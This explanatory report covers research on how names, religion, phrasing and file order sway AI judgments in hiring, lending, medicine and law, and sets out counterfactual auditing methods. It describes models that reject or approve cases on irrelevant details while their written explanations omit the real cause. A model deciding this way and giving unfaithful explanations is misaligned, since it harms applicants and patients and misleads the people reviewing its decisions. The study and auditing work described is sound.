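# How incidental details sway AI judgments in hiring, medicine, lending and law

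## What does it mean for an incidental detail to sway a judgment?

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. Given a description of a case and a question about it, the model can return a judgment, such as whether to interview an applicant or approve a loan. Employers already use AI for such judgments, and health services are starting to. The judgments often look sensible, but they can depend on details that should not matter, such as a name, a turn of phrase or the order in which the files arrive.

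*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. The researchers showed Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (released in May 2025) two versions of a loan application that differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religion. The model rejected one version and approved the other, and neither of its written explanations cited religion. It treated the applicant's ratio of debt to income as an insurmountable concern in the rejection, but in the approval it judged that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. One pair like this could be a fluke, so the researchers made the same kind of edit to 2,500 loan files. Claude Sonnet 4 approved the minority-religion versions 3.7 percentage points more often.

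The sentence about religion is an *incidental detail*, meaning something in a case description that should not affect the decision. Religion is also a *protected attribute*, a characteristic (race, sex and age are others) on which discrimination law restricts decisions. Plenty of incidental details have nothing to do with protected attributes. In another of the team's pairs, an applicant with a good credit score asks for $73,937 to go on vacation, once in chatty English and once in formal English. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model from 2025, rejected the chatty version and approved the formal one. (The pair isn't perfectly clean. The formal version also mentions the applicant's family, which shows how hard it is to change only one thing.)

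A *proxy* is a feature that tracks a protected attribute without naming it, such as a neighborhood or an insurer. First names are the most familiar example. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for something desirable, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Rozado submitted each pair of files twice, swapping the gender labels the second time, so that neither sex had stronger files overall. The models picked the woman in 56.4% of cases. When Rozado deleted the explicit gender field, the figure fell only to 54.1%, probably because the names remained.

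### Tilts, arbitrary changes and real information

People use the word "bias" for several situations that call for different measurements and different remedies.

A **systematic tilt** is a tendency to favor or disfavor a group. When the detail is changed in many files, the decisions move mostly in one direction, as they did with gender in Rozado's experiment. A tilt can be specific to the kind of decision. When Rozado asked the same models to choose someone for a layoff, an eviction or a deportation, they picked the man 51.3% of the time, close to even. It would therefore be too broad to say that the models favor women, even about these 20 models in January 2026.

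An **unsystematic change** is one where an irrelevant detail alters decisions without favoring any group. Suppose an employer runs 1,000 résumés through a model twice, changing only the hobby at the bottom, and 40 applicants lose their interview while another 40 gain one. The net gap, the difference in favorable decisions between the two versions, is zero. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the decision changes in either direction, is 8%. The hobby changed the outcome for 80 people, but an audit that compared only group averages would miss all of them.

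The order of candidates in the prompt works similarly. In Rozado's favorable scenarios, the candidate listed first was chosen 57.2% of the time, a slightly larger effect than gender had. This preference is fairly consistent, but if the files are shuffled, it benefits individuals at random rather than any particular group. If an employer sorts files by surname, however, the order effect could systematically favor some ethnic groups, because surnames correlate with ethnicity.

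Some changes in a model's decisions are noise. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, and used 300 control pairs that differed only in punctuation or in a synonym such as "substantial" for "significant". Decisions changed in about 5% of those pairs. Swapping names and other demographic markers changed only 2.2% of decisions on average, and Basu and Chakraborty conclude that protections against demographic bias are broadly effective. That conclusion may be premature, because the share of decisions that changed doesn't show which way they changed. If most of the 2.2% went the same way, the resulting bias would be about as large as the effects Arcuschin and colleagues report, which range from 1.5 to 6 points.

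A changed judgment can also be a **justified response to information**, as when a model turns down a loan because the applicant's credit score has dropped. But the same words can be information in one file and incidental in another. Arcuschin and colleagues added "Fluent in Spanish" and some translation work to a résumé for an IT job at Meta, and QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in March 2025, went from rejecting the candidate to accepting her. The job did not require a second language, but the same line would be a real qualification at a clinic with many Spanish-speaking patients. The researchers therefore use "bias" purely descriptively, for any systematic shift that an attribute causes, and leave it to people who know the task and the law to decide whether the shift is wrong.

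A reader also can't always tell a justified response from a swayed one by looking at one file. Another of their loan applicants is a janitor with a stated income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged the income as implausible for a janitor, raised possible fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model treated the income as strong and approved the loan. It is reasonable to doubt that income, so a supervisor who saw only the rejection would probably have agreed with it. Someone would have to compare the two versions to see the fault.

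### Association in place of evidence

Researchers often describe this behavior as *associative*, meaning that the answer follows what tends to occur together in text, whether or not it is relevant to the question. These associations are often relevant. For example, low credit scores and loan refusals occur together in text because a low score is a reason to refuse a loan, so a model that works by association will get many cases right. It goes wrong when things occur together for some other reason.

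Semantic leakage occurs when an irrelevant concept in a prompt influences the content of a model's output. For example, some models complete "He likes yellow. He works as" with "school bus driver". This could be a reasonable guess, since the man's fondness for yellow is the only clue the model has about him. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested that explanation by attaching the clue to a different person, in prompts like "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". Although Henry's tastes are no clue to Michael's, all nine models tested still drifted toward the irrelevant concept more often than chance. Four of them drifted more than when the prompt concerned a single person.

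They then tried the same thing with gender stereotypes. When a sentence described someone walking past a stereotypically feminine place or thing, such as a cosmetics store, the models guessed that the person was female 34.8% of the time, compared with 14.2% when the person was just walking down the street. Across feminine and masculine concepts together, being near the thing shifted the models' guesses 73% as much as engaging with it, for instance by shopping in the store.

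These percentages don't carry over to a résumé or a medical note. Eight of the nine models were small open ones (versions of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral 7B), and the ninth was Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompts were a sentence or two long and contained nothing to compete with the planted concept. The experiment does undercut the idea that a detail has to be about the applicant to matter. A spouse's occupation or the name of a previous employer's street might sway a judgment, and a test that varies only the applicant's own characteristics would miss it.

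### Where institutions use these judgments

Hiring has the best figures on AI use. AI usually reads applications, matches them against a job description and scores or ranks them for a recruiter. In December 2025, SHRM, the US association for human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals. Of these, 39% said their HR functions used AI, and 27% reported it in recruiting, more than in any other area of HR. Among the largest organizations, 60% had adopted it somewhere in HR. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) found much wider use, with 58% of 1,500 US hiring managers using AI to screen résumés and applications, up from 35% in 2025. The two surveys asked different people different questions, and Resume Genius sells résumé tools, so SHRM's figure is probably safer for employers at large, although it is now a year old. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications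 gets as far the interview stage* (2026) attributes most rejections to AI filtering, at firms that receive more applications than their staff can read.

All of these figures are for "AI" in general. Some of the tools they count will be older software that matches keywords or adds up scores, and the share that are language models is unknown.

In medicine the typical task is triage, which means reading a description of symptoms and suggesting how urgent the case is or where the patient should go. England's National Health Service is adding AI triage to its patient app. In July, Stan's *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (2026) reported that the tool would direct people to a family doctor, a pharmacy or an emergency department and would reach 200,000 people in its first year. It also reported that health leaders were questioning the evidence behind the tool. The full rollout is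 due by April 2028, according to GMJ News' *NHS to Deploy AI for Patient Triage in Digital App* (2026).

Some emergency departments already give triage nurses advice from AI, though not necessarily from a language model. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Cheng, 2026) summarizes an evaluation of one such tool. With its help, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. Benefits like these are why hospitals want such systems. But a tool can raise average accuracy even if its advice shifts with a patient's name or manner of speaking, so these results don't settle whether this tool's advice does.

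In lending, a model can read an application and recommend approval or refusal, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan test. In law, a model's tasks can range from drafting documents to assessing whether a case has merit. Basu and Chakraborty say that institutions increasingly use language models for decisions that include lending and criminal sentencing, but they give no figures for how many lenders or courts do so. They tested models on invented cases, along with some built from real criminal records, so their results are evidence of how models would decide and much less of how often institutions use them.

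### Advice and automatic decisions

Most of these systems officially only advise, and a recruiter, nurse or loan officer makes the decision. In principle, that person can notice when a recommendation rests on an irrelevant detail. How much protection this offers depends on how they use the recommendation in practice.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined this in hiring. Its report *Recruitment rewired*, published on 31 March 2026, draws on evidence from more than 30 employers who talked to the regulator between March 2025 and January 2026. The tools screen CVs, score candidates' suitability, run online assessments and analyze behavior, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge (2026). The ICO counts human involvement as real only if a person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority, discretion and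 competence to change it. Most employers believed they met this test, but the report's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* concludes that in practice they were using the tools to make decisions automatically.

In one of its case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The hiring manager can see every candidate's answers and has been trained to review them all. But with many applications to get through, the manager reads the greens first, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The decision on the reds is therefore automatic, unlike the decision on the greens, even though a human clicked the button.

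Human review is therefore more likely to catch an incidental detail that helps a candidate than one that hurts them. If a stray detail lifts a weak candidate to green, the manager will read the file and may well spot the mistake, but nobody will spot it if the detail drops a strong candidate to red. The ICO's evidence came from volunteers rather than a formal audit, so it doesn't show how common the pattern is across the economy. In a survey reported in CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI*, only 6% of hiring managers said that AI could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. But the employers who spoke to the ICO also thought they were reviewing the AI's decisions, so such self-reports deserve some suspicion.

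### One model, many cases

A recruiter, like a model, can favor formal prose or be prejudiced about religion. The case for worrying more about the model doesn't depend on it being more biased than the recruiter.

Small shifts matter partly because of volume. A 3-percentage-point shift affects about 30 decisions in every 1,000, which is 15 people a year for a recruiter who reads 500 applications annually and 30,000 people for a model that screens a million.

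The other part is that people differ. An applicant whose manner puts off one loan officer can try another bank, where the officer has different biases. If both banks use the same model, the second application largely repeats the first, and even a quirk that harms no group on average can hurt the same person at every lender. It may not help much if the second bank buys its model from a different company. Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from five developers: Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, QwQ-32B from Alibaba, Grok 4.1 Fast from xAI, and three from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3). Every gender bias they found that the model's explanations left out favored women, and every such racial or ethnic bias favored minority applicants. They caution that quirks of the test files may have influenced the direction. If the pattern is real, though, these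 models lack the variety that lets the prejudices of different human judges partly cancel out.

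## Why do language models respond to details that should not matter?

Models from different developers may share biases because they start with the same kind of training, on much of the same public text. That training rewards a model for learning which things tend to appear together, but it has no separate step for learning which of those associations should count in a decision.

### From text to associations

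During training, a model receives part of a passage and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. Whenever "yellow" appears shortly before "school bus", the adjustment strengthens the link between them. The reason two words appear together is rarely stated in the text, so the model learns stereotypes in the same way as sound inferences.

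Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, worked out what the early steps of training write into a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. They found that the weights start out as combinations of three tables of statistics about the training text:

- **Next tokens.** This table records which token directly follows which. Its entry for tokens i and j is P(i) × P(j | i) − P(i)/V, where P(i) is how common i is, P(j | i) is how often j comes right after it, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The entry is positive if j follows i more often than it would if every token were equally likely. After s steps of size η, the model's output weights are roughly sη times this table.
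- **Interchangeable tokens.** Words such as "car" and "truck" tend to follow the same words, so the model learns to treat them alike.
- **Context.** This table records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in a passage, and it can link a country to its capital or an animal to its habitat.

The context table matters most for incidental details, because a detail can be many lines away from the decision. When the team trained a model on ordinary text, its weights closely matched the predictions, even after the early stage of training. But the mathematics covers a simplified transformer, and commercial models get a lot of further training. There is good evidence that co-occurrences enter the weights, but much less about how far they affect any particular decision by a finished model.

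When a model processes a prompt, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the point where the model writes next. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, measured the simplest effect of this. They asked GPT-2 XL and four Llama models to complete factual statements such as "Greece is located on the continent of", but put other text in front. Whatever they added became more probable as an answer, even a single random word like "Promotion". These words usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the distraction could multiply it by 10 to 100. When the researchers switched off the 3–10% of attention heads that they had linked to the effect, the models answered much as they did without the distraction. This is causal evidence that those heads contribute to the effect, at least when the model repeats a word unchanged.

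An incidental detail more often works through related words. Take the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", which calls for an occupation. The attention heads carry information about "yellow" to the end of the prompt, and the stored associations raise the probability of words that occur near it in text. "School bus driver" fits both the grammar and the color. A small increase in its probability is enough because nothing else in the prompt favors a different occupation. This explanation is an inference from the experiments above, which didn't trace this prompt through a model.

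### Measuring the pull of an irrelevant word

The school bus example comes from *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term semantic leakage. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, gave the school bus answer. When the researchers asked it for a recipe to use with a blue pan, it suggested blueberry pancakes. The literal meaning of idioms also affected its answers. In one example, a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking stayed home the next day with a hurt ankle.

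To measure this, the researchers paired each prompt with a control that left out the planted concept, such as "He works as a". Software then rated how close in meaning each answer was to the concept. A pair counts as 1 if the answer to the full prompt is closer, 0 if the control answer is closer, and 0.5 for a tie. The **leak rate** is the average across pairs, written as a percentage. If the concept has no influence, the leak rate should be 50%.

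All 13 models tested (three from OpenAI and ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3) had leak rates above 50% on the set of 109 prompts. GPT-4o's rate was 70%, 77% or 85%, depending on the software used to measure similarity. If about half of the unaffected pairs count as leaks by chance, a leak rate of 77% means that about 54% of answers actually leaked. Human judges gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a somewhat lower leak rate (67%) than the software did (71–77%).

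A model can leak less because its output depends less on the prompt. In *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage*, Smilga (2025) tested four small Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Leakage tended to rise with size, although the second-largest model often leaked most, partly because it kept repeating colors from the prompt. The smallest model mentioned the same tree in the yard whether the house was black, green, brown or orange. Smilga argues that leakage is a by-product of associative knowledge that also makes text varied and coherent. If so, it may be hard to remove without making the model worse at using context.

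Plain repetition seems to follow the opposite trend. Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*. They found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more probable in the output, but that this effect shrinks as models grow. Perhaps larger models repeat less while becoming more sensitive to what words suggest. This is a guess, because neither study compared the two effects in the same models.

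### Is the model building a profile of the person?

The charitable explanation for the school bus is that the model is inferring what the man is like and giving too much weight to the only detail it has about him.

The koala prompts described earlier count against this view. In their October 2026 experiments, Chen and colleagues attached the clue to a different person. If leakage came from profiling, it should have largely disappeared, but it persisted in all nine models across 246 such prompts.

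The gender experiment used 124 stereotypically gendered concepts, including shops, jobs, hobbies and academic subjects. In the direct version of a prompt, the person engages with the concept, for instance by working as a nurse or spending every weekend knitting. In the indirect version, the person only reads a news story about a nurse or gets a spam email about knitting. Each prompt had a control that replaced the concept with a generic phrase. As mentioned earlier, the indirect cues kept 73% of the shift in the models' answers, although a profiler should treat the two versions very differently, since almost anyone can get spam about knitting.

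The team also checked whether the pull exists before the model writes anything. After a sentence such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store", they added up the probabilities of female next words such as "She" and male ones such as "He", took the logarithm of the ratio, and subtracted the same figure for the control. The average shift toward the stereotyped gender was 0.81 for direct cues and 0.66 for indirect ones. The indirect shift was therefore 81% as large as the direct one, and enough to nearly double the odds of the stereotyped pronoun. Averaged over the models, indirect cues moved the odds toward the stereotype for 119 of the 124 concepts.

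This second measurement covers only four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B), in the versions without chat training. The chat versions gave almost no probability to the relevant words at that position. Neutral concepts used as controls, such as a coffee shop, also shifted predictions on the indirect prompts slightly toward female words, but this offset cancels in averages that combine female and male concepts.

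These results are strong evidence that profiling is not the whole explanation, at least for these models. Writers seldom mention things for no reason, so a cosmetics store in the first sentence of a story often hints at what follows. The models may be making a reasonable guess about why the writer included a detail, rather than about the person described. That would make leakage more understandable, but no safer in lending, where a file may mention something only because a form asked for it.

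### Associations behind neutral answers

After training a model to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and avoid offensive output, a stage called *post-training*. In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025) examined what bias remains afterward. They started with GPT-4, which looked unbiased on standard tests. In 98% of cases where a question didn't contain enough information to answer, it correctly replied that it couldn't tell, rather than relying on a stereotype.

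The team then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people sort words into paired categories. People tend to be faster when the pairing fits a stereotype, even one they sincerely reject. Instead of timing the language model, the researchers gave it two labels, such as "girl" and "boy", and asked it to write one of them next to each word in a list.

The score is calculated by adding the shares of words under each label that fit the stereotype, then subtracting 1. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. In one typical response, GPT-4 labeled seven words "boy", five of them sciences, and seven words "girl", five of them humanities, for a score of 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the team found consistent biases on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

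Some of what looks like racial bias may be an association with the colors. The biggest effects came from the words "black" and "dark", which English also uses for gloom and evil. Names of African and Arab origin produced smaller effects, and Asian and Hispanic names produced none.

The researchers also tested decisions by having a model write short profiles of, for example, a Black and a White job candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 more often recommended the White candidate for the executive post. Across the eight models, decisions again showed bias on 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word lists did. The researchers used comparisons because psychologists find that these reveal more bias in people than separate ratings do. A tool that ranks applicants against each other might therefore show more bias than one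 that scores them separately, but this experiment didn't compare the two.

### Grammar mistaken for subject matter

Models can also form associations with a sentence's grammatical pattern. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) studied *syntactic templates*, or recurring sequences of parts of speech. Their best-known example is the question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?" and still got the answer "France".

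To show how this arises, the researchers trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, on artificial data in which each type of fact had its own template. The largest version, with 13 billion parameters, then completed 94% of facts correctly in their usual template but only 40% in a template from another type of fact. It still scored 93% in the usual template when the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, so the grammar was outweighing the meaning. Neither larger size nor instruction training eliminated the problem. The Paris question is an extreme case, however, because the trained models gave the expected answer only 13–24% of the time when the researchers filled the usual template with random words.

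The evidence for commercial models is weaker. In a test that swapped in synonyms, GPT-4o classified the sentiment of short messages with 69% accuracy on familiar templates and 36% on unfamiliar ones. But the researchers didn't know which templates GPT-4o had seen in training, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with it. That sorting alone would produce some drop in accuracy. The researchers call the GPT-4o results speculative, and they didn't test reasoning models.

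If the effect carries over, it could help explain cases like the vacation loan that Gemma 3 27B refused when the request was in chatty English and approved when it was in formal English. Informal grammar may be more common in weaker applications in the model's training text. This is conjecture, since the OLMo-2 experiment was about facts and contained no loan applications.

### New stereotypes from a few early results

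These routes all start with something in the training data, but a model can also pick up a group bias while it works. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*. In their hiring game, a model fills 40 vacancies in a fictional city, one at a time. For each job, it chooses among four applicants, one from each of four invented groups (Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki), and then learns whether the hire succeeded. The model isn't told that every applicant has a 90% chance of success at every job.

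If a Tufa does well as a doctor, the model tends to keep choosing Tufas for similar jobs, so it gets no evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. The researchers measured the resulting segregation on a scale from 0 to 2. A score of 0 means every group's jobs are spread evenly over four types, and 2 means each group does only one type. Random hiring scores 0.25, because 40 hires never come out perfectly even, and human players scored 0.84. The leading models of the time averaged 1.39, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 1.83. Newer and larger models segregated more than their predecessors. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as Claude 3 Haiku when the models answered directly.

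The groups usually ended up in different jobs in each game, which suggests that early luck was responsible rather than an association with the invented names. This was less clear for Claude Sonnet 4 without step-by-step prompting, because its assignments varied less between games.

Sticking with what works is arguably sensible when 90% of hires succeed. Consistent with this, most models segregated less when the researchers cut the success rate to 10%. But this habit also kept models from finding real differences between groups. In a version where each group was best at one type of job, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the best group only 26.3% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Doubling the number of rounds didn't help.

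The game requires the model to see the results of its earlier choices, so a screening tool that starts a new conversation for every résumé can't form a stereotype this way. An AI agent that keeps notes on past hires could, though the experiment didn't include real applicants.

### What post-training and longer reasoning change

Post-training makes models less likely to express open prejudice, but it doesn't seem to reduce leakage. In tests by Gonen and colleagues, instruction-tuned versions of Llama generally leaked more than versions without that training. For Llama 3 8B, the leak rate rose from 70% to 78% on one of the similarity measures. The researchers suspect, but haven't tested, that instruction training increases leakage because it rewards specific, informative answers, and an answer built around the planted word is specific.

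Telling a model to avoid a concept may not remove its influence. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models given such an instruction largely stopped mentioning the concept, but their output stayed closer to it in meaning than when the prompt didn't mention it. By analogy, an instruction to ignore an applicant's religion could keep religion out of the model's explanation more than out of its decision. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025), however, found that targeted prompts can reduce the effect of irrelevant emotional wording on the tone of a model's output.

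Many newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-labeling test with and without this step, on 15 stereotypes:

| Models | Average bias without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
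| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The OpenAI row compares two different models, so reasoning may not account for all of that drop. The Claude result better isolates the effect of reasoning, because the researchers switched it on and off in the same model.

Apsel and Jones then tried words with no social content. "Cause" is neutral but tends to appear near bad things, such as damage and illness, while "restore" tends to appear near good ones. Reasoning didn't significantly reduce these associations in any model. They suggest that reasoning gives a model a chance to apply values it learned in post-training, which cover race and gender but not neutral words like "cause". If they are right, reasoning might do more to protect applicants from a racial stereotype than from a reaction to their hobby or writing style.

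Reasoning could even worsen bias that comes from the model's own experience. In the hiring game, o3 segregated the groups more than any non-reasoning model did. Wu and colleagues suggest that stronger models draw firmer conclusions from past outcomes and so explore less.

### From short prompts to case files

Most of these experiments used a sentence or two, or a short list of words, so the models had little information besides the planted cue. A loan file contains income, debts and a credit history, which should reduce the effect of a stray detail. The hiring researchers saw something similar in a variant about resettling refugees. Adding each person's age and education reduced segregation by ethnic group in most models, and reduced it more than adding hair color and tattoo shape did.

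The effect sizes also fit with dilution. Walking past a stereotypically feminine place raised the share of "female" answers by about 20 percentage points, while the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found in fuller files ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. But the models, cues and questions differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. A long file could also contain several cues that point the same way, such as a name, a neighborhood and a school, and their effects might add up.

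The idea that leakage explains the shifts in loan or hiring decisions is therefore still conjecture. A direct test would switch off the parts of a model that carry an irrelevant detail while it assesses a complete file, then check whether the gap between its decisions on two versions of the file closes. Liu and Chu did something similar for repeated sentences. They traced the effect to 2–4% of attention heads and could turn those off without hurting the model's performance. Researchers have also begun to look for internal traces of race in mortgage decisions, as a later section describes. Institutions can already check whether their own systems are affected by comparing decisions on two versions of a file, which works whatever the mechanism is.

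## How does a counterfactual test work, and when does it mislead?

For decades before language models existed, social scientists compared decisions on two versions of a file to find out whether employers discriminate. Many of the method's strengths and weaknesses first showed up in that work. Two versions of a case that differ only in the detail being tested are called a *counterfactual pair*. If the decisions differ, either the detail caused the difference or something else varied between the two runs. Much of the method consists of ways to tell which.

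### From employers to models

Employment statistics can't show whether an employer treats equally good applicants differently, because the employer knows things about the applicants that researchers don't. Some researchers therefore trained pairs of actors, one White and one Black or Hispanic, and sent them to apply for the same jobs. Critics pointed out that two people always differ in more than race. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which could affect how they behaved at interviews. In a *correspondence audit*, researchers instead send matched fictitious applications to real decision-makers and compare the responses.

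For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. They usually sent four résumés per ad, randomly giving two of them White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other two Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names. Eight extra years of experience would have raised the callback rate by about as much as this gap of 3.2 percentage points.

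In the largest recent audit, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,600 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with distinctively White names and 23.0% of those with distinctively Black names, a gap of 2.1 points after adjustment for other characteristics. A fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, men and women did equally well, but some companies favored men and others favored women.

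Audits of models usually use these gaps as the human baseline. The gaps cover only first contacts for particular kinds of US jobs, so they can't be assumed to hold for human judgment in general.

Models are easier to test than employers. An employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice, so economists send different résumés and assign the names at random so that differences in quality even out. That gives a good estimate of the average gap, but it can't show which applicants would have fared differently under another name. A model that starts each request afresh doesn't remember the earlier version, so a researcher can submit the same file twice, changing only the detail being tested. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) adapted the employer design in this way to test 14 models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. The next section describes their results.

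### Choosing the detail and building the pairs

The researcher first has to decide which detail to test and how to convey it. Researchers usually convey race, for instance, through a name. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records but which many people didn't recognize as Black.

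A name that signals race often signals social class too. In tests for *AgentFairBench* (2026), one model rated 93% of the Black-coded names as lower status, a Qwen model rated none of them that way, and human raters did so for 56%. A model that treats Black and White names differently could therefore be responding partly to perceived class.

Economists have checked indirectly whether employers respond to the social class a name suggests. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked up how many mothers of children with each name had finished high school. Within each race and sex, names with better-educated mothers didn't get significantly more callbacks. If class mattered much, employers should also have treated names of the same race and sex differently, but Kline and colleagues found no clear sign that they did. Neither check is decisive, because each name gets few callbacks.

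A test of gender is cleaner when it varies class separately. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of how models respond to users in Chile, used ten status-neutral first names for each gender. In another part of the experiment, the researchers combined male and female names with high- and low-status ones to estimate the effects of gender and status separately.

Using several names per group also helps, because a single name may have its own associations. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) used two per group, which is enough to reveal such an effect but not to average it out. Even a well-chosen set of names tests only one way of signaling group membership, and *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) found that the answer can depend on which signal the researcher uses. An auditor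 who cares about race in general should also test other cues, such as dialect or an explicit statement.

A counterfactual test has to measure a decision, because a model may link a surname to an elite university without favoring applicants with that surname. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) stresses this distinction. The word-labeling scores in the previous section are evidence of associations, and a counterfactual test shows whether such associations affect decisions on applications.

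Next, the researcher makes the two versions, which must match in every other respect and still make sense. If an auditor changes a patient from female to male but leaves a pregnancy in the notes, the model may react to the contradiction. If the auditor deletes the pregnancy, the medical case has changed. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, deal with this by listing in advance the combinations of patient characteristic and medical task where a difference could be clinically justified, and excluding them from any claim about bias. In other cases, it is enough to change the dependent details as well, such as the graduation year when the age changes. (Some philosophers doubt that swapping race is coherent at all, which a later section takes up.)

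The prompt must also stay the same, including instructions unrelated to the detail being tested. Bellibatlu and colleagues got this wrong in a pilot with four *vignettes*, short written cases used to test how a person or a model decides. When the model declined one step of the reference version, they sent the prompt again with a note that the patients were fictitious. Two comparisons briefly looked like evidence of bias, but the researchers had to discard them because the wording differed as well as the patient. Their software now uses one fixed instruction for each step.

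### Counting the flips

Suppose a lender submits 1,000 loan files to a model, each in two versions, A and B. The model makes the same decision on both versions of 940 files. It approves 40 only in version A and 20 only in version B.

The decision flips in 60 of 1,000 pairs, a flip rate of 6%. Version A gets 20 more approvals than version B, so the net gap is 2 percentage points.

To judge whether the gap could be chance, researchers often use **McNemar's test**. It ignores the 940 pairs with no change, since they favor neither version. If the detail makes no difference, each flip is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With *b* flips in one direction and *c* in the other, the test statistic is

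(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

The −1 is a small correction for counts being whole numbers. Here the statistic is (|40 − 20| − 1)² / 60, or 361/60, which is about 6.0. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of at least 6.0 about 1.4% of the time. The lender has fairly good evidence that the model favors version A.

Now suppose the 60 flips split evenly, 30 in each direction. The flip rate is still 6%, but the net gap is zero and the test statistic is practically zero. An auditor who reported only flip rates couldn't distinguish this model from one that favors A.

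The number of pairs also matters. If the lender had tested only 250 files and found 15 flips, split 10 to 5, the flip rate and net gap would be the same as in the original example. But the statistic would be 16/15, or about 1.1, and a split at least that uneven is common by chance. An auditor can't fix this by running the same few files under more names, because versions of one file tend to succeed or fail together and so contain less information than the same number of separate files. Researchers handle this by *clustering*, which means calculating the uncertainty as if each file, rather than each request, were one observation.

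The employer audits also show differences in both directions. In Bertrand and Mullainathan's study, 111 employers called back more of the White-named applicants and 46 called back more of the Black-named ones, and this imbalance is the evidence of discrimination. The 46 didn't necessarily prefer Black applicants, because the résumés also differed in other ways.

### The noise floor

A 30-to-30 split may mean that the detail matters a great deal but helps some applicants and hurts others. It may instead mean that the model is inconsistent, and that 60 decisions would have changed even if the lender had submitted the same version twice.

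Rerunning the same cases, either unchanged or with only trivial changes, gives the *noise floor*, which is how often the decision flips anyway. If the noise floor is 1%, only about 10 of the 60 flips are likely to be noise, and the detail probably caused most of the rest. If it is 6%, there is no sign that the detail had an effect.

Models are often inconsistent because they choose each word partly at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. In August and September 2026, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured this inconsistency in AI agents that take a patient through several steps, from triage to prescribing. They ran 16 vignettes ten times each through a service that reported its model as Claude Haiku 4.5. Between pairs of identical runs, 8.7% of decisions differed. The rate was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for whether to be cautious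 about controlled drugs. The prompt gave no criteria for that caution, so some of the inconsistency may come from a vague question. Across six models, the average noise floor (the rate at which identical runs differ) ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither the model's size nor its developer predicted it.

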